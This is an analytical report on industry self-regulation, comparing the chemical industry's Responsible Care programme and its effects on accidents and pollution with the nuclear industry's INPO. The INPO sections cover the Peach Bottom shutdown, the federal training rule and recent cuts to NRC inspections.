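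The association's other measure, members' grading of their own progress, covered procedures rather than results. Outsiders struggled to get more detail. In 1992 U.S. PIRG telephoned 192 plants in the programme with nine questions about their policies. Of these, 58% responded, and only 17% of the respondents answered all nine. Li, Khanna and Martina Vidovic report in a 2014 draft paper on accidents that the American Chemistry Council refused to tell them which companies were members between 2002 and 2004, despite repeated calls and emails.

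### Accidents

The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%. For accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, they estimate a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9%.

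An accident here means one that companies had to report to OSHA, with at least one death or three people in hospital. Such accidents are rare, with 304 in nearly 24,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year).

Plants owned by Responsible Care members had more accidents than other plants. The claim that the programme reduced accidents rests on an estimate of how many those plants would have had without it. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same study, gives both the recorded rates and the estimates.

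| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-members, recorded | Members, recorded | Members, estimated with the programme | Members, estimated without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Process accidents and breaches related to the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The accident rates in the last column are inconsistent. Members could not have had 6.70 process accidents and code breaches per 100 plants but only 4.31 accidents altogether, because the first figure counts a subset of the second. The rows can disagree because Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each one separately. This contradiction is a sign that the estimates are imprecise, and so are the significance tests. The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the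 reduction in fatal accidents is not significant.

The estimates without the programme rely on another instrumental variable, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that are hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires plants to control these with the best available technology. The paper argues that a firm with a large share has to cut its pollution anyway, so it can follow Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost and join for the good publicity. It also argues that the share should not affect accidents directly, because capturing fumes before they leave a chimney is a different job from fitting guards to machines or watching the pressure in a reactor.

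The second half of this argument is plausible, though firms that emit mostly hazardous pollutants may also handle more dangerous materials in ways the control variables miss. The first half is open to question. Li and Khanna used the same variable in their draft with Vidovic but expected the opposite effect, because firms already paying for compulsory controls might not want the extra cost of a voluntary scheme. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, firms with a larger share were more likely to join, but since economists have predicted opposite effects from the same instrument, it is hard to rely much on either explanation.

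Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used propensity score matching. They used each plant's known characteristics to estimate how likely its owner was to be a member, then compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had a similar likelihood. With this method, they estimated that the programme prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

The two methods can give different results because matching accounts only for differences that the researchers can see in their data, such as size or past inspections. If members' plants were more dangerous in some way that the data do not record, perhaps because they ran reactions at higher pressures, matching would pair dangerous plants with safer ones and make the programme look less effective than it was. Instrumental variables are meant to correct for such hidden differences, and the researchers did find signs that the unseen factors which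 made firms join also made accidents more likely. But a poor instrument can produce a large error, especially when accidents are so rare that a handful more or fewer changes the answer.

The lower figure is easier to believe. If the programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, members would have had about 2.25 per 100 without it. That is roughly twice the rate at other plants, which is conceivable for bigger plants doing riskier work. The higher figure implies that members' rate would have been almost four times that of other plants without the programme. Even the lower figure would mean that the programme prevented nearly 30% of members' accidents, a large effect for a scheme that had never expelled anyone.

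The study's lower estimate of the savings is $180 million a year. This assumes $26 million in property damage per accident, a figure from studies of accidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. That looks too high for many of the accidents in the data, since OSHA also counts a worker's death from a fall as an accident.

The effect may also have been temporary. In the draft with Vidovic, Li and Khanna estimated a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the programme helped only its early members in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Their sample had 150 accidents, half as many as in the earlier study, so they could have missed a modest effect.

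### Outside auditors

King and Lenox blamed the programme's poor results on the lack of penalties and hoped that independent checks would help. Compulsory certification tested whether they would. Members had to obtain a certificate between 2005 and 2007 and renew it every three years.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years (a method called difference-in-differences). This removes any fall in accidents that all plants shared, such as one caused by better technology. They found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents, and accounting for firms' decisions to join did not change the result.

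Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants over the same years and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. This published result does not support the theory, proposed in the 2014 draft on accidents, that outside audits help where a scheme is failing and add nothing where it already works. The draft based that theory on preliminary results that showed members' pollution falling faster after certification.

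These results don't prove that audits are useless. Accidents were so rare by then that the 2014 draft's sample has none at members' plants in 2004 or 2009, so only a very large improvement would have shown up. The draft also counts every member as certified from 2005, although some had until the end of 2007 to pass, which would make any effect harder to detect. Pollution is a better test because every plant has some to report each year. The audits' design probably explains the results better than these statistical problems do. Auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, and a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions.

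### What investors noticed

Even if members' plants became no cleaner, and safer only for a while, companies may have benefited partly through protection from the damage caused by one another's accidents. One company's mistakes can lower its competitors' share prices. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, for instance, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company making the recall.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King looked for the same pattern in chemicals. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries and kept 92 that killed or injured someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations departed from their expected level over the next five days. Their sample had 735 firms.

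A company's shares fell by about 1% on average after it had an accident, and a death lowered them by a further 2.6%. The harm to other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. Accidents at members' plants also seem to have done less damage to the rest of the industry than they otherwise would have.

The fall in harm after 1989 could have other causes. Memories of Bhopal were fading, and the accident rules of the 1990s may have reassured investors as well as workers. The finding about members' accidents is harder to explain this way, since new laws applied to members and non-members alike. Barnett and King suggest that a member might explain an accident to the public better, or that earlier plant tours and meetings had left people less alarmed.

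King and Lenox compared chemical companies with fishermen. Fishermen who share a fishing ground suffer directly if one of them takes too much, so their association has to protect the fish. A chemical company suffers from another's pollution mostly through the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think, without making plants safer.

### Why accidents and not pollution?

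Taken at face value, the studies suggest that the same companies, under the same codes, had fewer accidents but polluted no less. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by what each improvement costs a company and what it earns. Accidents cost a firm money in lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them just by being more attentive. Responsible Care got their attention by making chief executives sign a yearly report and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company that spent the money might get nothing back.

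This account is sensible, and it fits the modest evidence that the worst polluters did respond. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, membership seemed to raise pollution less at plants that were dirtier to begin with, as one would expect if the dirtiest plants still had cheap improvements to make and felt the most pressure from their peers. The account also fits the larger estimated fall in the accidents that the codes were meant to prevent, but that estimate comes from the table row with the impossible number. Another weakness of that row is that an accident could be counted because an inspector had cited a breach of the rules. If inspectors were gentler with members, as Li and Khanna's study of planned inspections suggests they may have been, some members' accidents would have gone uncounted.

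Reputation offers a related explanation. An explosion makes the news and can hurt every company's shares, so members had good reason to put pressure on careless ones. Routine emissions are less dramatic, but the Toxics Release Inventory had embarrassed companies too, and members still did not cut pollution faster than similar non-members.

Differences in reporting could account for part of the gap. Deaths are hard to overlook, but plants estimate their own emissions. If members did this more conscientiously, they would look dirtier than they were, a possibility King and Lenox raised about their own results. But this would explain members' slow improvement only if their reporting became more careful over time, since constant over-reporting would not affect the trend.

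The gap between the two results may also be small. Two research teams, using several methods, found either no improvement in pollution or a slight worsening. The accident result comes from a single team, is barely significant and is not visible in the years from 1995 to 2010. If the true effect on accidents was near the lower estimate and lasted only a few years, then Responsible Care did a little for safety and nothing for pollution, and the incentives could explain a difference that small.

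The timing suggests that the safety gain did not last because federal regulation caught up with the programme. When the programme began, no federal rule required chemical plants to analyse their process hazards, so a company that followed the codes could be ahead of its competitors. The federal accident rules of 1992 and 1996 then required much the same precautions of any plant with enough dangerous chemicals on site. According to Li and Khanna's draft with Vidovic, the American Chemistry Council itself recognised by 2002 that regulation had caught up with its codes.

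## How does the nuclear industry's institute hold reactor owners to its standards?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over the companies that own American reactors. It sends engineers from other companies to examine each plant, grades the plant, and reveals the grades to all the owners' chief executives in a closed meeting. The owners' mutual insurer charges more for plants with poor grades. Responsible Care never included anything as intrusive. American reactors have run much more reliably since INPO began. But in the 1980s one owner failed to act on INPO's warnings for more than two years, and its top executives left only after the federal regulator had shut the plant.

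### What the accident commission asked for

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, to find out why the accident had happened. In October 1979 it told the industry that it must "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". The commission wanted strict public standards, but it also thought a company could meet every regulation and still be unsafe. For example, the owner's operator training programme had met the federal standards, which the commissioners called "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

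So they also asked the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". They wanted standards for management and operating procedures, independent evaluations of each plant, and somebody to collect and analyse operating experience from every plant and spread the lessons quickly.

Reactor owners had already begun setting up INPO when the commission reported. The commissioners named the "recently created" institute as a body that might do this work, although its founding is usually dated to December 1979, two months after their report. They expected a stronger federal regulator to work alongside INPO and never proposed the institute as an alternative to public rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its power to license plants, fine their owners and order them to stop operating.

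### Evaluations and grades

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) described how it worked, because the commissioners wanted oil companies to set up something similar. A team of about twenty people spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. About a third of the team were permanent INPO staff, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers from other companies who joined for that one evaluation. INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

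The evaluators look at maintenance and engineering, watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe a reactor starting up or shutting down. They avoid checklists, which INPO thinks encourage managers to tick boxes. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO sets objectives beyond the NRC's minimum requirements and lets each owner decide how to meet them. Responsible Care also let companies choose their methods, but at a reactor, people who do the same job elsewhere judge whether the method works. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

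INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40% to 50% had a 2, and the remaining 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies that ran reactors and disclosed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Executives sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling plant. At dinner afterwards INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of all the guests and did not mention the others.

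Attendance was compulsory, and executives took it seriously. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

Owners also pay less to insure plants with top grades. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacing its electricity. NEIL expects its customers to belong to INPO, and an owner that left would have to show that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none has ever tried to do. INPO membership is therefore hard to avoid for companies with working reactors, though the law doesn't require it. Several start-ups designing new reactors have yet to join.

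NEIL doesn't insure owners against claims from the public, and the companies that insured them against such claims received no INPO reports in 1991. Safety grades were therefore linked only to the premiums for insuring owners' own losses, though an accident bad enough to hurt people nearby would usually wreck the plant too.

### Training and event reports

INPO also accredits each plant's training programmes, and the NRC relies on that accreditation. As of 2011, INPO reviewed the programmes every two years. Kemeny's commission had found that training could satisfy the regulator and still leave operators unready, a weakness that this accreditation addresses.

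The commission's request for shared experience led to INPO's event reports. Staff review mishaps at individual plants and send every owner reports of those that could happen elsewhere. In February 1990, for example, INPO warned the industry about a type of pressure-relief valve after several plants had set its nozzle incorrectly, which could make the valve leak and disable the safety system it was attached to. INPO also posts lessons from its evaluations on a private website, without naming the plants.

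In 2010 INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, which owners paid according to the number of reactors they had. It matches industry salaries, so it can hire people whom a government agency could not afford. It does not lobby. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the oil spill commission that INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. The chemical makers' association, by contrast, ran Responsible Care while it fought right-to-know laws.

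### Secrecy

INPO needs owners to be frank about their mistakes, and it has long argued that they will be frank only in private. Its officials told GAO that if its evaluations were shared more widely, plants would give evaluators less information, and a company worried about public blame would aim only to meet requirements, not exceed them. This is plausible, but the secrecy also means that people living near a reactor can't find out its grade.

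The NRC may read INPO's evaluations on condition that it does not publish them. In 1990 the agency told its resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, to read every evaluation of their plant but not to take away a copy. This left little in government files for citizens to request.

The NRC had copies of the event reports, and Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. A federal district court ruled against the group in 1990, and the full bench of the federal appeals court in Washington did the same on 21 August 1992. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) treated the appeals court's decision as the new leading case on business secrets. The decision lets the government withhold any commercial or financial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally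 make public, according to the summary in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

The rule gives a regulator some reason not to demand information it can get voluntarily, because the information would lose this protection if it were compelled. The harm to the public was limited in this case, since owners must report the basic facts of most significant events to the NRC, which publishes them. But INPO's analysis of those events and its opinion of the plants stayed secret, so they could not embarrass the NRC into acting. Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

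### Why owners watch one another

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why reactor owners accept this oversight. Rees argued that an accident at one plant can put every owner out of business, so each company's future depends on the worst performer. The utilities had acted independently before Three Mile Island, but afterward they united against what Rees called a "mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

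Suppose that 26 companies own reactors and that a serious accident at any of them would cost each company 100 units. One careless owner has a 20% chance of causing an accident, and it could remove that risk by spending 60 units. Its own expected loss is only 20 units, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. The other 25 owners together expect to lose 500 units, so they would gain a great deal by persuading it to fix the problem, helping it do so or even paying for the fix themselves.

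Being hostages therefore gives the careful owners a strong reason to press the careless one, but it gives the careless one little reason to improve, so it can free ride, as in the chemical industry. INPO's meetings and NEIL's premiums add to the careless owner's costs, but in the example they would have to add 40 units before it chose to be careful.

Nuclear owners are also in a better position to put pressure on one another than chemical makers were. They are few, use similar machines, and all belong to INPO. They know that a public body can close their plants, a shared threat much more definite than a bad reputation.

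### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The most famous test of INPO's influence was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where the Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant and that INPO then helped to bring down the company's leaders. Documents from the time support the second claim better than the first.

INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984. It told the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work and that plant managers expected their superiors to overrule them if they were strict. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

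The NRC also had warnings. It fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator sitting at the reactor controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had been pretending, to fool the inspector. Thomas Murley, a senior NRC official, described the episode to Maryland's members of Congress in testimony that the agency filed with a memo by Gutierrez (1987), in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*.

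INPO returned ahead of schedule in December 1985 and gave Peach Bottom a 5. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, a history by the campaign group TMI-Alert, reports that the evaluators listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of which concerned how people did their jobs. The oil spill commission wrote in 2011 that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for another fifteen months. Managers were so defensive when they met to discuss the findings that Pate sent Everett a special letter.

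In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the chain reaction. Similar incidents had already happened at other plants, and Pate went to Philadelphia to complain that the company had not trained its operators on them. INPO can inform every owner about a mishap but can't make owners pass the information on to their crews. The NRC fined the company $200,000 that June for a series of operator errors, and the NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November.

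INPO's October 1986 evaluation found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. Over the next few months, according to allegations that the company itself later collected, nearly all the control-room operators were inattentive or asleep at some point. This was the plant's worst failing, and it became known soon after the grade rose, through six General Electric engineers rather than an evaluation. The company had hired them in late 1986 to make the shifts more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw and, when that had no effect, told the NRC.

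On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. In the order, quoted in Lochbaum's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (2018), the NRC called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety" and cited the company's record of violations as well as the new investigation. In May, Gutierrez, an NRC lawyer, also recorded a third-hand allegation that an operator had twice had to wake a sleeping NRC inspector.

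Everett then asked INPO for help, and it assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise the company. The company's first recovery plan, in August, dealt mostly with the plant and barely addressed headquarters. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well win the NRC's approval but that any improvement was unlikely to last. But the NRC also rejected the plan's account. INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 in September 1987. When its team presented more findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

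INPO even had to struggle for documents. In December 1987 the company refused to show it the internal investigation into the sleeping, and gave in only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. INPO's reviewer found a stack of documents seven inches thick, with no written analysis. Witnesses had said that everybody in the control room was asleep, and that licensed operators played video games and had rubber-band fights.

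On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed shift staff and plant managers from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters to account. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, writing that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and Everett retired in April.

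INPO had correctly identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but could not make Everett act. By October 1987 the shutdown was costing the company an extra $5 million a month for replacement electricity, and its directors were asking INPO for briefings. INPO probably hastened the departures by warning those directors in its letter that the same managers would fail again in new posts. But the NRC had also blamed headquarters by then, and without its public shutdown order the directors would have had much less reason to listen to INPO. The order therefore put most of the pressure on the company, and INPO helped direct that pressure at the people in charge.

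The letter also differed from INPO's usual methods. For three years INPO had given its opinion privately to the executives it was criticising. The letter went above those executives, and its contents soon became public. Pennsylvania's governor wanted more disclosed, and in September 1988 the state ordered the company and INPO to hand over their files, which the company appealed.

Pate and the NRC disagreed about what should happen next. The company planned to add more independent monitors, which Pate thought would weaken the authority of ordinary managers. He suggested that resentment of the outside engineers from General Electric had made the operators behave worse. He may have been right, but the NRC found out about the operators' behaviour because of those engineers.

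The reactors did not restart until May and December 1989. The NRC had proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. In 2007, a contractor's armed guards at the same plant were also sleeping on duty, and one of them filmed it. The NRC confirmed there had been a problem but did not fine anyone or shut the plant. Both times, the public learned of the sleeping because people working at the plant reported it.

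Ellis told the oil spill commission in 2010 that, during its first fifteen years, INPO had persuaded some owners to shut plants or delay starting them. If so, INPO sometimes succeeded where it failed at Peach Bottom. But those owners would have known that the NRC could force them to act, so these cases don't show what INPO could achieve alone.

### Fewer shutdowns, and several possible causes

American reactors have improved greatly since the 1980s, when a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 the average was zero. An automatic shutdown happens when a protective system detects a dangerous condition and stops the chain reaction, so fewer shutdowns mean that fewer things are going wrong. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 63% of the maximum possible to about 91%, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. These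 figures come from Ellis's evidence, but it is very unlikely that he invented a trend this large.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, since every American reactor owner is a member and there is no one to compare them with. The NRC was changing its own methods in the same years, and by 1989 it had published *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*, a ten-year account of its response to Kemeny's commission. Owners also had a financial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

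Because there were no plants outside INPO to compare with, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its effects on the country's reactors in 1998. According to Camacho's summary, they found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. A model can show that these effects are plausible, but its estimates depend heavily on what the modellers assumed would have happened without INPO.

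After some states deregulated electricity, utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent power producers, and critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors and at the ones that utilities kept. It found little evidence that safety had deteriorated after the sales, and some measures improved. INPO was evaluating both groups, so the study can't measure INPO's effect. INPO may have kept the new owners careful, or they may have found that a reactor that rarely breaks down earns more.

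Shutdown counts and output are also poor guides to rare disasters, because a plant can run smoothly while something serious is going wrong. Inspectors can miss such problems too. In the summer of 1984 an NRC team examined how managers ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Soon afterwards, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the plant's feedwater system, which helps carry heat away from the reactor. The NRC had identified a weakness in that system in 1979 but had given the owner time to study alternatives to a new pump. The agency concluded that it had to examine the machinery as well as the management. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar to management inspections like the one in 1984, but more comprehensive.

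In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were checking the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has argued that both have at times inspected plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. But the NRC missed the corrosion too, which suggests that public funding does not solve the problem.

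## Has the nuclear institute replaced any public regulation?

INPO has replaced public regulation in one area, the training of plant staff. The industry's objections helped delay a federal training rule for nine years, and when a court forced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write one, the agency wrote it to fit INPO's system for approving training programmes. In other areas, INPO has mostly supplemented the NRC's work, under an agreement that leaves all legal authority with the NRC. This division of work may be changing, as the NRC is cutting its routine inspections by more than a third, arguing that owners run their plants well, and most of the start-ups in a federal reactor programme have not joined INPO.

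### The training rule

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act became law in January 1983. A clause sponsored by Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission guidance" on training plant staff. The industry later emphasized that this wording allowed guidance instead of regulations.

The NRC's staff sent the commissioners a draft rule in February 1984, according to *Training and Qualification*, the agency's own history of the dispute. The draft relied on a "systems approach to training", which the Defense Department already used. A company would work out what each job required and base its training on that. If a technician had to test a safety valve, for example, the company would list the steps, teach them and check that the technician could carry them out. The NRC would judge whether each company's programme was good enough.

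INPO had started accrediting training programmes six months earlier, beginning with five at Duke Power's Oconee plant. That February, its retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, asked the commissioners to wait until the industry could draft its own proposals. He said a federal rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". An official of an industry committee on management and staffing added that, under such a rule, owners would settle for meeting the NRC's requirements instead of aiming higher.

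This argument had some merit, since the Kemeny commission had found that training could meet the federal standards and still be shallow. But it would also apply to almost any public rule, and the draft didn't prevent anyone from exceeding it. Not all the NRC commissioners trusted the industry, either. In a related dispute that year over how much experience reactor crews needed, Commissioner Gilinsky wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

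The staff revised the draft twice, but in March 1985 the commissioners published a policy statement instead. They endorsed INPO's accreditation and promised to make no new training rules for two years if the industry kept its pledge to get ten key programmes at each existing plant ready for accreditation. They wrote that they were acting "in recognition of industry initiatives underway to upgrade training programs". The private scheme forestalled public rules, and the evidence for this is much better than anything in the chemical industry's record, because the regulator itself cited the scheme as a reason for holding back.

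INPO kept its side of the bargain. It opened a National Academy for Nuclear Training in September 1985 and had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites within five months. Zack Pate, by then INPO's president, threatened to name companies that missed their deadlines, although INPO usually keeps its grades secret. NRC staff watched INPO's teams at work, audited training at eight companies and reported progress. But they had no plants outside the scheme for comparison, and the mishandling of control rods at Peach Bottom, which Pate blamed partly on missing training, happened in the middle of the two years.

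Public Citizen, the campaign group that also sued for INPO's event reports, thought the policy statement fell short of what Congress had ordered. Judges rejected its first lawsuit as too late to challenge the 1985 statement and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal of a separate petition. The NRC issued a slightly revised statement in November 1988, and Public Citizen sued again within 60 days.

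In April 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the group in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. The court held that Congress had told the agency to set binding requirements and that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". The full court refused to rehear the case, and in November the Supreme Court turned down an appeal by the industry. The ruling did not forbid the NRC to rely on private accreditation, so the agency could keep INPO's system as long as it also issued a binding rule.

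In 1991 the NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected a new staff draft of the training rule as "highly prescriptive" and likely to disrupt the industry's programmes, and they told the staff not to go beyond what INPO already accredited. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, came out in April 1993, and plant owners had until November to comply. It requires owners to train several groups of plant staff using the systems approach. The NRC announced that accredited programmes already complied and need not change. Licensed control-room operators come under a separate rule, and the NRC examines them itself.

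The 1993 rule was a case of both hardening, because the industry's practice became law, and delegation, because the NRC relies on INPO for much of the checking. Both the 1984 draft and the 1993 rule required the systems approach, so the industry's resistance changed who does the checking more than it changed what the law requires. Under the 1984 draft, the NRC would have evaluated each company's programme. Since 1993, an accrediting board managed by INPO has done most of this, while the NRC monitors the board and inspects training when it sees signs of trouble.

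Wilkinson's prediction was also wrong, or at least too broad. The NRC issued a binding rule and accreditation continued, though the agency had deliberately written the rule to allow this. The public also gained a little from the change, because INPO had to place its accreditation criteria in the NRC's public document room.

The accrediting board can put a training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Neither step automatically means the owner has broken the federal rule, because INPO's "standard of excellence" is higher than the legal minimum. Under the procedures described in the NRC's history, the resident inspector reads INPO's report at the plant and decides with colleagues whether the problem threatens safety. The inspector's public report mentions any safety problem but not the accreditation status, so local residents may never learn that INPO found their plant's training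 inadequate.

This arrangement works only if the NRC monitors INPO, and budget limits have sometimes made that difficult. Scheetz (2016), an NRC official, summarised that year's meeting between the two bodies on training and recorded the agency's warning that its budget might restrict its monitoring. INPO was meanwhile lengthening the accreditation cycle from four years to six. When a member of the public asked whether that was too long, INPO replied that it staggers its reviews so that each plant gets one every three years, and that it had added a training specialist to its ordinary plant evaluations.

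### The memorandum of agreement

Since the 1980s, the NRC and INPO have set out who does what in an agreement that they revise every few years. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) is one version, and Miller (2023), in a summary of that year's training meeting, refers to another, dated December 2022.

Under the 2007 text, the NRC licenses and regulates plants, and INPO promotes "excellence" in running them. The agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever it thinks its duties require it to, although it will try to warn INPO first. Most importantly, the NRC's legal responsibilities and powers "are paramount", and nothing in the agreed plan for sharing information reduces them.

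INPO gives the NRC its event reports, data on equipment failures and selected measures of plant performance, and the NRC keeps nearly all of this confidential. In return, INPO gets mostly what the public gets, because the NRC generally can't share information it withholds from everyone else. Each body may send observers to the other's inspections. The NRC also nominates outsiders to the accrediting board, who have full votes.

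Other clauses amount to regulatory relief. The NRC intends to "minimize NRC inspections that duplicate INPO evaluations" where it thinks this appropriate. It will also pursue problems that INPO finds only if they are significant for safety and the NRC has "no other reasonable alternative", on the grounds that INPO has its own ways of getting owners to act. Chemical plant owners had no such written promise from their inspectors. But INPO's ways of getting owners to act had failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, and the NRC knew this when it signed the October 1988 version, which already contained nearly the same clause about problems INPO finds.

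In 1990 Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' group that wanted to close a reactor in upstate New York, complained that INPO was operating "in lieu of the NRC" and keeping its findings secret. Senator D'Amato (1990) forwarded the complaint to the NRC. The group cited leaked INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which it said described problems that the NRC had not dealt with when it licensed the plant.

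The complaint was overstated, because the NRC still ran its own inspections and could read INPO's reports. But the group was right that duplicate inspections have some value, since the NRC publishes its findings and INPO does not. If the NRC skips a visit because INPO has just made one, the plant may be no less safe, but there will be no public report.

### Fewer federal inspections

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to meet fixed deadlines for licensing reactors (POWER, *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). He also ordered it, in section 5(g), to revise its inspection programme to reduce "unnecessary burdens". Congress had pushed in the same direction a year earlier with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which asked the agency for ways to improve its oversight.

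Every American plant gets a minimum set of NRC inspections each year, which the agency calls the baseline. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reported for CNN on an internal document in which officials proposed to cut the hours by 40% overall. The cuts by subject were:

| Subject of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
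| Reactor safety | 30% |

In February 2026, Michael King, the NRC's senior staff official, sent the commissioners the formal proposal, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). It would cut total inspection hours by 38%, which would take a site with two reactors from 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250.

Officials argued that owners already do these things well. Jeremy Groom, who was running the NRC's reactor office, told staff in a video that the agency spends a lot of time on security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness but finds little there, because owners "largely have taken control of those". King's paper gave supporting figures going back to 2000. The annual number of events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60%. Emergency shutdowns had roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. Serious inspection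 findings were about 70% less common after 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed how it graded security findings. For 2025 the agency put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

These are real improvements, but it is less clear that they justify fewer inspections. All the figures come from years in which the inspections took place, so they don't show what would happen with fewer. Matthew Marzano, one of the five commissioners, wrote in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) that engineering inspections mostly turn up minor findings because their purpose is to measure how close equipment is to failing.

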